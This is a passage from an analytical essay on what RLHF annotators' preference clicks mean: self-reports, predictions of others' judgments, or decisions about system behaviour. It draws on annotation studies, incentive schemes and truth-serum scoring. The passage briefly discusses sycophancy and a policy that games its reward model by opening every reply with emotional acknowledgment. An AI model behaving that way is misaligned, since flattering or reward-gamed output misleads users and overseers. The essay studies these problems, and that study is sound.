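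### How much disagreement is in attitude

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why annotators disagree, using individual labels from two existing datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators said which response they preferred in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response in about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness, from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences from the scores. Leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, the researchers found that annotators disagreed about which response was preferable on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The datasets differed in much more than their questions, so the gap does not show that asking about preference produces more disagreement.

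The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten types, grouped into four classes. Disagreement over a pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
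| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

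Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement came from "individual predilections" rather than annotators' mistakes. This was a useful correction in 2024, when developers commonly treated minority labels as noise. But most of the types describe how the responses differ, which does not show whether the annotators differed in attitude or in belief. Dana may click the shorter reply because they like short replies or because they believe most applicants stop reading after three lines, and the researchers would count both under length.

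Aesthetic taste is the clearest case of disagreement in attitude. One request in the study was for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", and two people can know everything about two such recipes and still prefer different ones. Disagreement over errors may be in belief or in attitude, because, as the researchers note, some annotators may miss an error while others notice it and mind it less. When a request can be read in more than one way, annotators may share every attitude and differ only about what the user wanted. For example, when a user told the model to pretend to be a database server, one response described the server's qualities and the other displayed its command prompt.

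Stevenson thought that ethical disputes almost always involve both kinds of disagreement, so he would have expected this mixture. He suggested separating them by checking whether people still disagree once they agree on the facts. Developers could try this with labels by telling Dana and Sam that the applicant is confident and has ten minutes to spare, then asking them again. If both now click A, they had probably differed in their beliefs about the applicant. If they still differ, a difference in attitude becomes more likely, though they may also differ in beliefs that nobody has thought to check. Zhang and colleagues collected no new labels, so they could not run this test.

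A more recent survey, *Beyond Consensus* (2026), sorts disagreement by three sources: the data, such as ambiguous text; the task, such as an unclear question or a poor interface; and the annotators, including their backgrounds, preferences and errors. This separates disagreement caused by a badly worded question from disagreement caused by a difference in taste. The survey allows for combinations, as when people from different groups read the same ambiguous sentence differently. It also distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. But even systematic variation need not reflect attitudes. An annotator who always chooses the shorter reply may prefer short replies, or may have a fixed and false belief about what users read.

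The distinction affects what developers should do about disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favored one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even when trained on every label rather than just the majority's. They then built reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. These were better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping the division makes sense if half the annotators like blunt replies and half like gentle ones, but if half of them missed an invented date, a developer would do better to correct the labels.

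## The label as a prediction of other people's judgments

Annotators rarely judge responses for their own use, because the system has to suit other people. An annotator might therefore set aside their own beliefs and tastes and pick the response they think someone else would choose, which makes the label a prediction of that person's judgment.

This would explain why Dana, who prefers the gentle reply, might click the blunt one without feeling dishonest. It would also explain why developers check labels about tone. Even if no fact makes one tone better, there is usually a fact about which tone someone else would pick. The best evidence for this reading is how companies select and train annotators.

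### Designers, users and the public

An annotator may be predicting the judgment of one of the system's designers, the user who wrote the prompt, or a member of the public. The InstructGPT project gave annotators reason to think about all three. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt.

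The researchers acknowledge that "we are aligning to our preferences", since they wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They also chose annotators partly for agreeing with them. Applicants ranked responses and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared these judgments with their own, using 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. Coyne treats the project as a clear case of annotators standing in for designers.

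But the researchers also told annotators to work out what the user wanted, and to skip a prompt if the user's intention was very unclear. In the instructions for the project's final evaluations, one mark of a helpful response is answering the question users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators, who had only the prompt to go on, may have misjudged what some users intended.

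Under the same instructions, annotators were supposed to decide borderline cases by considering which output they would "rather receive from a customer assistant" helping them with the task. Dana could apply this rule by imagining that they wrote the cover letter, while keeping their own temperament. Dana would then choose the gentle reply, and the click would be a self-report about an imagined situation. Dana could instead imagine being this particular applicant, who may just want to fix the letter and send it quickly, in which case the click would be a prediction of the applicant's preference.

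Both the screening and the rating scales relied on annotators' sense of what other people would think. OpenAI wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, and asked applicants which groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for. In a separate task on toxic language, annotators were to give the middle score to text that was slightly toxic or "could be considered toxic by some people", so an annotator can give that score to a sentence they find harmless.

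The researchers also asked annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An annotator could therefore rank the same two responses in opposite orders without changing their mind about either. Such a reversal could mean that the annotator was giving the designers' verdict, or that they were giving their own verdict on two different questions.

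### Learning the researchers' answer

For an earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. They defined the task as producing summaries that were "as good as possible, according to our judgments", and hired annotators because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves.

Stiennon and colleagues were this explicit because annotators for a forerunner of the project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. So they had new annotators start by labeling a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons immediately told them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept annotators who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the lowest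 performers. The written instructions listed six qualities of a good summary but gave no rule for trading them off, a skill annotators would "pick up through practice and feedback".

On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers more often (77% of the time) than researchers agreed with one another (73%). We would expect this if annotators had learned to predict the researchers' judgments. Suppose each researcher independently gives the group's usual answer with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.73 when q is about 0.84. An annotator who always guessed the usual answer would therefore match a randomly chosen researcher about 84% of the time, compared with 73% for a second researcher.

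The margins of error on the two figures overlap, which weakens this evidence. The researchers might also have picked people who already shared their taste, or both groups might have recognized the same good summaries. The InstructGPT study offers some support for these explanations. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of annotators without screening them. These annotators agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group, and preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's about as often as the screened group did. If the screened annotators had mainly learned the private tastes of OpenAI's researchers, the unscreened group should have differed from them more.

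### How checks and pay reward prediction

A gold label is an answer that a company decides in advance and uses to check annotators. Researchers may supply it themselves, as Stiennon and colleagues did, or take it from other annotators. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of how people label quotations with AI help, tested understanding with items on which earlier annotators had largely agreed. For one set of quotations, 13 or 14 of 15 annotators had agreed on each of the four test items. Someone taking that test scores best by predicting the majority's answer. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, lists agreement with experts as a standard criterion for deciding which annotators to keep.

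Suppose Dana earns 50 cents per comparison. One comparison in ten is a hidden check, and failing a check costs Dana an average of $10 in lost future work. Dana prefers B but thinks there is a 70% chance that the gold label is A. The expected cost is 0.1 × 0.7 × $10, or 70 cents, for clicking B and 0.1 × 0.3 × $10, or 30 cents, for clicking A. Dana therefore saves an average of 40 cents by clicking A, almost as much as Dana earns for the comparison.

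In general, the expected saving from clicking A is

cL(2p − 1)

where c is the share of comparisons that are checks, L is the cost of failing one, and p is the probability that the gold label is A. Clicking A pays whenever p is above one half. Dana's own preference matters only as a clue to the gold label, and the question's wording matters only if it changes what Dana expects the gold label to be. This holds even for "Which do you prefer?", where a gold label makes little sense.

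Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour, so no single answer cost an annotator money, but the threshold for staying on the project created a similar incentive. Suppose an annotator's own choices match the researchers' on 70 of 100 comparisons, and the threshold is 75. If the annotator can recognize 10 of the 30 disagreements and switches those answers, they reach 80 and keep the job.

The incentive to predict other people's judgments disappears if companies check labelers' effort instead of their agreement with others. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive. The researchers dropped 151 of 972 judgments for reasons such as incomplete pairs and failed attention checks, but they don't list choosing the unpopular answer as a reason.

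One could object that pay explains why Dana clicks A but doesn't change what Dana asserts by clicking it. A student who writes what the examiner expects still asserts it. Likewise, if the question was "Which do you prefer?", Dana has misreported a preference, whatever the motive. This seems right when annotators see only the question and suspect that someone is checking their answers. It is less convincing for Stiennon and colleagues' annotators, who had learned from feedback that the right summary was the one the researchers had chosen. Both sides understood what the click was for, so these annotators were closer to the witness who agrees beforehand to nod at the attacker.

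Little direct evidence shows how often annotators answer for the checker. Milagros Miceli and colleagues did fieldwork at two companies that label images, and reported in 2020 that annotators largely adopted the interpretations their clients imposed. But labelling images is quite different from choosing between two replies. For *Label from Somewhere* (2026), researchers asked annotators to judge text from their own social position and interviewed them about it. Some became less sure of their perspective and revised their answers, while others found the exercise demanding and put in less effort. So annotators may not answer from their own standpoint by default, but the interviews don't show whose standpoint they otherwise adopt. An experiment could test whether they answer for the checker by telling only half of them that researchers will check their answers, and comparing the two groups'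 choices.

### How well people predict one another

If annotators do predict other people's choices, their labels are only as accurate as those predictions. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Students who agreed thought most others would agree too, and students who refused thought most would refuse. Ross and colleagues called this tendency the false consensus effect.

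The tendency is sometimes reasonable. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that a person's own choice is evidence about other people's. Suppose Dana has no idea what share of people prefer B and treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so Dana's best estimate is 50%. If Dana prefers B, Dana should raise the estimate to two thirds, because one person drawn from the population prefers B. Someone who starts with the same assumption but prefers A should lower the estimate to one third, so the two will disagree even if both reason well.

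In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) tested how well people predict what offends those who differ from them politically. They showed Americans YouTube comments on cable news videos and asked how offensive they found each one and how offensive supporters of other parties would find it. About 20 people rated each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. The figures below compare the groups' majority answers for general comments, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

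| Group predicting | Group whose answers they predicted | Match between the predictions and that group's own answers | Match between the two groups' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 |

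Asking people to predict another group's answers hardly helped. The predictions matched that group's answers at most 0.04 better than the predictors' own answers did, and in two cases they matched worse. A researcher studying what offends Republicans would have learned about as much by asking Democrats what they themselves found offensive as by asking them to predict Republicans' answers.

The predictors often agreed with one another, though. On comments about abortion, Republicans and Independents had an agreement score of 0.57 on what Democrats would find offensive, but their predictions matched the Democrats' own answers no better than chance. Democrats' answers to these comments didn't match anyone else's either, so they may have been unusually hard to predict. Still, Weerasooriya and colleagues warn that a moderation team without Republicans could consistently make the same wrong judgments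 about what offends Republicans. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) later analyzed the same data in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* and found that Republicans agreed with one another more when predicting for other groups than when answering for themselves.

Predicting what a typical user wants from a cover letter may be much easier than predicting how people will judge a political insult. But developers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of good labels. If the labels are predictions, high agreement may show only that the annotators share a stereotype of the user.

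Some recent projects explicitly ask annotators for predictions. In *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), annotators chose the response that a particular famous person would prefer. Under the instructions, a false response could be the right choice because preferences need not be factual. The researchers thought that the task was ambiguous and that some annotators didn't know enough about their famous person. For *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read a description of an imaginary programmer and judged which response would serve that person better. The researchers told them not to judge by correctness.

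### Asking for both answers

A project can ask annotators separately what they prefer and what they expect others to prefer. OpenAI seems to have done something like this in a project on contested topics. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts from a hypothetical user. OpenAI says that participants ranked the responses by their own preference. The data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, include a "personal" ranking with reasons, and *coval world prefs*, a dataset derived from the project, contains separate "world" rankings. The "world" rankings are predictions in the sense used here only if they are forecasts of what people around the world would choose, but they could instead be judgments about what would be best for those people.

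How an organisation pays for answers affects whether people give their own judgments or predict other people's. In a 2013 paper, the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber measured social norms about sharing money by asking participants to rate how socially appropriate it was to split a sum with a stranger in various ways. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one. This made the task a coordination game, in which people do well by giving the same answer as everyone else. A participant with unusual moral views has no reason to report them, which is fine if the aim is to learn what people regard as the shared norm. A company that rewards annotators for agreeing with the majority sets up much the same game. It might learn what tone annotators consider acceptable for a condolence letter, but not how many of them like that tone.

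The psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward people for their own answers instead. In his method, the Bayesian truth serum (2004), each person gives their own answer and also predicts how many people will give each answer. The score for their own answer is

ln(actual share who gave it / average share predicted for it)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the average is a geometric mean. A second score rewards accurate predictions. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted, even if it is still in the minority.

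This works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about others', as in Dawes's argument. Suppose that people who prefer the blunt reply, A, think 75% of people share their preference. People who prefer B, including Dana, think that 60% prefer A. If everyone else answers honestly and each person trusts their own forecast, they should expect these scores:

| | Expected score for clicking A | Expected score for clicking B |
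|---|---|---|
| Someone who prefers A | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| Dana, who prefers B | −0.13 | 0.28 |

Both do better by clicking the reply they prefer. Dana expects B to lose the vote 60 to 40 but expects fans of A to underestimate B, so the average prediction of B's share should be only about 30%. If the company had paid people for matching the majority, Dana would have clicked A.

Prelec designed the method for subjective data, and the score uses only people's answers and forecasts. Pandita and colleagues therefore seem mistaken in thinking that it is less suitable for subjective judgments because it requires a single truth on which experts agree. A more serious limitation is that it requires people to start from roughly the same beliefs about the population and to expect everyone else to be honest. The method belongs to a wider family known as peer prediction, which scores each person's answer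 against other people's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that honesty is only one of several stable outcomes under these methods, and that in some of the others people earn at least as much for answers that contain no information. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) points out that these methods also usually assume people care only about their average score. An annotator who needs to reach a cutoff to earn a bonus may care more about avoiding a low score.

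*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents the truth serum and related methods as ways to reward honest subjective answers when nobody can check them, as is usually the case with preference labels. Several recent projects apply these methods to AI models instead of annotators. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes using Prelec's score to train a language model not to tell users what they want to hear, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train models.

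Asking both questions can also help find labels that are sincere but false. Prelec and two colleagues showed this in 2017 by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, so picking the answer that is more popular than predicted gives the right result where a majority vote fails. A similar method could work for preference labels if annotators who notice an invented date in a confident response also realize that most of the others will miss it.

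To help find out what annotators mean by "better", researchers could ask people which reply they prefer and which most users would prefer, then select those whose answers differ, such as Dana. On another day, they could ask those people which reply is better. If most of them chose the reply they expected users to prefer, that would favor the prediction reading over the self-report reading.

### What a prediction is about

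When annotators predict one another's labels, the labels can agree without reflecting what anyone thinks of the replies. Dana might click A because Sam would, while Sam clicks A because Dana would. The economist John Maynard Keynes described a similar problem in 1936. He imagined a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a set of photographs, and the winner is whoever comes closest to the average choice. Sensible entrants ignore their own taste and try to guess what the others will guess. Annotators whose pay depends only on matching one another could likewise settle on always clicking the longer reply.

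This shows that not every judgment of the replies can be a prediction of another judgment. Annotators could still be predicting, because the people they have in mind are usually not annotators. The applicant will prefer one reply, or would if they saw both, and that preference can make Dana's prediction true or false even if no annotator has a view of their own.

The objection is more troubling when annotators are predicting the designers' judgments, because someone has to produce the gold labels. If the researchers who write them are predicting users, then annotators are predicting predictions, but those predictions are still about a user's preference. If the researchers are judging for themselves, their labels could be beliefs, expressions of approval or decisions, so the question of what a label means now applies to the researchers' labels. There may also be no settled answer for annotators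 to predict. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on the difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed together. They probably had no shared verdict on some pairs of summaries until they discussed them.

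## The label as a decision about how the system should behave

When OpenAI's researchers discussed a pair of Reddit summaries and agreed on the better one, they may have been deciding what would count as a good summary rather than discovering it. They could do this because they ran the project. Similarly, an annotator who knows that their choice will train the system might pick the reply they want it to give.

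A labeler making such a choice may be deciding one case or teaching the system how to behave in general. Suppose Dana thinks this discouraged applicant should get the gentle reply, B, but also thinks the chatbot gushes too much in general. Dana would click B to decide this case, but A to teach the chatbot to be blunter, even though Dana thinks A is worse for this applicant. A company that took a click on A as Dana's belief about what would help the applicant would get that belief backwards.

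### Three reasons to heed a label

Coyne's paper has the fullest discussion of annotators as decision-makers. Coyne asks why the designers of a system should pay attention to a label, especially one they disagree with, and describes three models of annotation that lead to different answers.

On the *extension* model, annotators judge as the designers would, in cases the designers have no time for, so designers who think a label is wrong have no reason to keep it. On the *evidence* model, a label is evidence about something the designers could be wrong about, so ignoring it would be irrational. That may be a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or a community's views, such as what its members find offensive. On the *authority* model, annotators have some right to settle the matter, so designers have a reason to comply even if the label doesn't persuade them. If a club lets its members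 vote on the color of the clubhouse and they choose green, the club has a reason to paint it green whether or not green is the best color.

Coyne argues that each model calls for a different way of collecting labels:

| Model | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy | Against the designers' gold labels, or by agreement between annotators | Usually one winner per pair; disagreement counts as noise |
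| Evidence of a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Whether the output is true, given what the annotator knows | By agreement between annotators | Usually one winner per pair |
| Evidence of a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Whether most people would find the output offensive | By neither method | Keep the share of annotators on each side |
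| Authority | A random, representative sample | Whether the system should be able to produce the output | By neither method | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

The last column makes a difference in the cover letter example, where 60% of people like the blunt reply more. A company estimating the community's views should record the 60%, but one that lets annotators decide how the system should behave may have to adopt the blunt reply, because majority rule selects one winner.

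Coyne treats testing against designers' gold labels as a clear sign of the extension model, but this seems hasty for factual questions. Findeis and colleagues themselves planted the errors in their answers, so a test against their gold labels would measure accuracy rather than deference.

Coyne finds all three models in published work. One example of the authority model is jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. Their method models every annotator in a dataset and lets the system's operator choose which groups should determine the result, and in what proportions. Coyne counts this as authority because the result depends on who the annotators are. But the operator picks the jury and so keeps much of the authority.

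### Mixing the models

A company can't give annotators authority over how the system should behave while also using them to extend its own judgments. To extend its judgments, it would have to screen annotators for agreement, coach them with worked examples and overrule them when they disagreed, which would remove the independence that authority requires.

Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since labels can't match both the designers' opinions and the facts when these differ. Coyne allows an exception when the designers want labels to reflect something other than their own opinions, such as what the community considers harmful. In that case, the annotators who know the community best are also the most useful to the designers.

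Authority and evidence are easier to combine. Coyne borrows a comparison with juries from the philosopher David Estlund. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random. Even so, an annotator may feel torn between giving the answer they think is true and the one the people they represent would want.

The first of Coyne's three ways to get this wrong is *self-defeat*, in which parts of a project work against each other. For example, a company that wants to learn community standards defeats its own purpose if it drops annotators who disagree with its staff. Coyne's examples from real projects are milder. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT annotators for agreement with its researchers, but also for sensitivity to what different groups find offensive. Anthropic left judgments to its crowdworkers but discussed hard cases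 with them on Slack. The OpenAI example may fall under Coyne's own exception to self-defeat, if the researchers wanted the model to respect what various groups find offensive.

*Fragmentation* happens when vague instructions lead annotators to do different jobs. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators often agree so little. Fragmentation can also raise agreement. Suppose 100 annotators judge the two replies to the cover letter. If they all click the one they like more, A gets 60 clicks. Now suppose half of them, with the same mix of tastes, think they should predict which reply the majority prefers, and all predict correctly. A gets all 50 of their clicks and 30 from the other half, or 80 in total. The gap between the scores rises from 0.41 to about 1.39, though nobody's taste has changed.

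*Misattribution* happens when a company's public account of its labels doesn't match how it collected them. For example, a company might remove the annotators who disagreed with its staff, then announce that the public had chosen how its chatbot discusses politics. Coyne considers this particularly worrying because the company would seem to have handed over some of the responsibility for harm while keeping control. Coyne compares it to what the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call "agency laundering".

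### Why the models don't settle what annotators mean

Coyne's models resemble the readings of a preference label, but they concern why designers should heed the label, not what the annotator means by it.

Labels meant to extend the designers' judgments are most naturally predictions of those judgments. But if a company happens to hire people who share its researchers' taste, they can extend the researchers' judgments just by choosing what they like. Labels meant as evidence are most naturally reports of what the labelers believe, but designers can also learn what a community likes from self-reports, predictions and expressions of approval.

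People can exercise authority by helping to decide something, even if they don't think of themselves as deciding it. A voter who marks a ballot only to show which candidate they like still helps to elect someone. Coyne similarly argues that when annotators are asked only which output they prefer, designers can treat the question as a chance for them to exercise authority instead of a request for evidence. Conversely, Dana may click A to steer the chatbot, and the company may record the click as data about taste.

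So a company could follow one of Coyne's models perfectly and still be wrong about what its annotators were doing. Experiments on people who know they are training a machine provide more direct evidence.

### Bargaining while an AI learns

Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool ran several such experiments with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money. If the other accepts, both are paid accordingly; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

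In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) asked each participant to accept or reject 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The offers ranged from $1 to $6. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. The participants training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3), but the two groups accepted offers of $4 or more about equally often.

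Participants might have rejected unfair offers to get better offers for themselves later. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they told 127 people that they would face the AI they trained, told 107 that only other people would face it, and told a control group of 101 nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and they did not differ significantly from each other. They also accepted somewhat fewer fair offers, probably because they were less willing to take $4.

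Rejecting an offer cost participants very little, because the bonus was only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting $3 cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake. But low stakes are realistic for annotation, since Dana loses nothing by clicking A instead of B unless the company checks the answer.

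Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found the same shift across five experiments in a larger project, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 people, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers then invited participants back and told them that their responses would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI kept up the new behavior, which the researchers attributed to habit.

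That persistence makes it harder to read the label as a decision about the system. A person who turns down $2 when no machine is learning from it isn't deciding how a machine should behave. They may have decided earlier and kept the habit, or they may never have been thinking about the machine. The researchers did not ask about motives, and Kool says in WashU's account that the experiment may just have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The 2023 experiments also showed a picture of a webcam only to the training groups, to remind them that an AI was learning from them, and some people may have played more fairly because they felt watched.

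*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, had people train an AI to respond to offers that they or other participants would make later. Those who expected to make the offers themselves could gain twice by accepting unfair ones, because they would be paid now and the AI would learn to accept unfair offers from them later. Participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people relied more on intuition than on deliberation. The rejections are good evidence that most participants weren't calculating their own gain, but a person might also decide after deliberating that an AI should reject unfair offers.

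People may also hold machines and humans to different standards. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that participants applied different norms to a person and a language model when rating how socially appropriate each possible choice in two such games would be. So an annotator's own choice, even a considered one, may be a poor guide to what they think the system should do.

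These studies give some reason to doubt that people choose the same way when their choices train an AI as they otherwise would. But none of the participants were comparing two chatbot replies, and rejecting an offer is different from answering a question.

### Rewards as signals

Annotators who want to teach a system need some idea of how it will learn from their labels. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) compared two expectations a teacher might have about a learner. The teacher may expect the learner to want the reward, so the right behavior has to earn the most reward. Or the teacher may expect the learner to treat the reward as a sign of what the teacher wants. A child who gets candy for using the toilet might conclude that using it is a good way to get candy, or that using it must be the right thing to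 do.

The two ideas lead to the same teaching when the learner makes a single choice, but can lead to different teaching over a sequence of actions. In an example from Ho and colleagues, an owner wants a dog, Fido, to walk along a path into the house, and gives him a biscuit for every step towards it. If Fido takes the biscuits as signs, he learns the route. If he only wants biscuits, he learns to walk back and forth forever, because each step back sets up another rewarded step forward. If the door is three steps away, walking straight in earns three biscuits, while twenty steps of pacing earn ten. The owner can prevent this by rewarding Fido only when he gets inside, or by punishing steps back enough to cancel the biscuits.

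A learner of the sign-reading kind works by Bayesian inference:

P(goal | feedback) ∝ P(goal) × P(f₁ | goal) × P(f₂ | goal) × …

Here the goal is the behavior that the teacher has in mind, f₁, f₂ and so on are the rewards and punishments so far, and ∝ means "is proportional to". For each behavior the teacher might want, the learner estimates how likely the teacher would have been to give this feedback. It uses rewards such as biscuits only as evidence of which one the teacher wants.

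If teachers keep giving feedback that would make a reward-seeking dog go in circles, they are probably not thinking of the learner as a reward-seeker. Ho and colleagues looked for such feedback in three sets of experiments. Participants rated single actions by virtual dogs, trained a virtual dog programmed to improve over time, and trained learning algorithms, some of which sought rewards and some of which treated feedback as a signal. In all three sets, participants had a strong bias towards using feedback as a signal. People seem to think of punishment in a similar way. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a message to work as well as a harmful one.

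This method can't show how an annotator expects the system to interpret a click, because each comparison is a single choice. If annotators resemble Ho and colleagues' participants, though, they expect the system to work out what they meant. RLHF does this only in part. It uses clicks as evidence of hidden scores when training the reward model, but then rewards the policy for high scores. Suppose annotators favor replies that begin by acknowledging the user's feelings, and mean this as a sign that the chatbot should be considerate. The policy may learn to open every reply that way, including replies to people who want a train timetable.

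### Taking a lesson literally

A learner can also misjudge whether a person is teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Milli and Dragan consider a robot that learns a human's objective by observing the human's behavior. A literal human just pursues the objective, like someone driving the way they want to drive. A pedagogic human acts to teach the objective to a robot that takes behavior literally. The robot can assume it is observing either kind of human.

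The robot can therefore make two mistakes, and Milli and Dragan proved that it is worse to treat a literal human as a teacher than to take a teacher literally. The human and the robot share a single payoff, written here as U(human, robot), and the definitions give the ordering in two steps:

U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic human chooses whatever works best with a literal robot. The second holds because the literal robot learns from a literal human as well as any robot can.

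This seems to favor ordinary reward models, which treat each click as a noisy attempt to pick the better response. Even if annotators are teaching, a literal reading should work well. But the proof assumes that teachers know how the robot learns, and Milli and Dragan distinguish this model of a teacher from how people really behave. Participants in Treiman and colleagues' 2023 study did not know how the AI would learn from them, and Ho and colleagues' participants tended to teach as if the learner could read their intentions.

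A teacher who is wrong about how the learner works can mislead it badly. Suppose Dana judges 100 pairs like the one about the cover letter and thinks the blunt reply is better in 60 of them. To make sure the chatbot learns to be blunt, Dana clicks the blunt reply 90 times. A reward model that takes the clicks literally would infer an average gap between the scores of 0.41 from 60 clicks, but about 2.20 from 90. If Dana had known how the reward model worked, Dana would have stopped at 60. A reward model that corrected for exaggeration could recover the right gap from Dana's clicks, but it would also shrink the gap for Sam, who clicked the blunt reply 90 times because it was better in 90 cases.

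### Whether annotators are in a position to decide

People who don't know that their clicks affect a system aren't deciding how it will behave, even if the clicks change it. Annotators may know in general that their labels train a model, but Dana can't tell whether a click on A will make the chatbot's replies shorter, blunter or quicker to mention typos. Little research shows what annotators think they are doing. Coyne calls for interviews with them and for studies of how instructions change their approach to the work.

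Even a well-informed annotator may lack the authority to decide how the system should behave. Coyne lists sources of authority such as consent, fairness and democratic representation, and being an annotator does not by itself provide any of them.

Coyne replies that a group can have authority that its members lack. Some philosophers argue for choosing lawmakers by lot. Most people would object to taking orders from one random stranger, but they might accept the decisions of a large, representative group. Coyne imagines annotators as a "mini-legislature" whose decisions would always give the company a reason to change the system, even if its staff disagreed. One objection is that the annotators answer to the company, which sets up the process. Coyne points out that governments create independent agencies, some of which supervise the government itself. A company could likewise set up a panel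 and then not interfere with it.

This shows that annotators could have authority, but few seem to have it now. OpenAI's screening for agreement, for example, ruled out a representative panel. A panel that only compared responses would also be unlike a legislature, because legislators can read a bill before they vote, whereas annotators never see the general rule that a reward model learns from their comparisons. The company also chooses which responses they compare. Collective Constitutional AI avoids some of these problems. A representative outside group chooses written principles, and an AI model then applies them to particular responses, so the members can at least read what they are adopting.

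Coyne wants annotators to decide only some questions. Whether a drug dose is correct is a question of fact, so labels about it should count as evidence. A representative panel is better suited to deciding whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Although the winner is a matter of fact, whether to answer is a political choice that affects the public.

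Coyne leaves tone mostly to the designers because it is their product and nobody else has a right to decide how it talks, though annotators may know more about what customers like. If that is right, a company that asks annotators to compare a blunt reply with a gentle one usually isn't asking them to decide anything. Dana can still click A, but only as a way of lobbying the company for a blunter chatbot.

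## Whether a settled attitude lies behind the label

An annotator who clicks A to lobby for a blunter chatbot already knows what they want. Others may have no view on how to criticise a cover letter until they see two replies, and perhaps none even then. This is a problem especially for the report and expression readings, because annotators can't truthfully report a preference they don't have or sincerely express approval they don't feel. Both readings therefore seem to require an attitude that exists before the click.

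Researchers have looked for settled attitudes by secretly swapping people's choices and asking them to explain the result, and by asking people for the same judgment twice.

### Explaining the wrong choice

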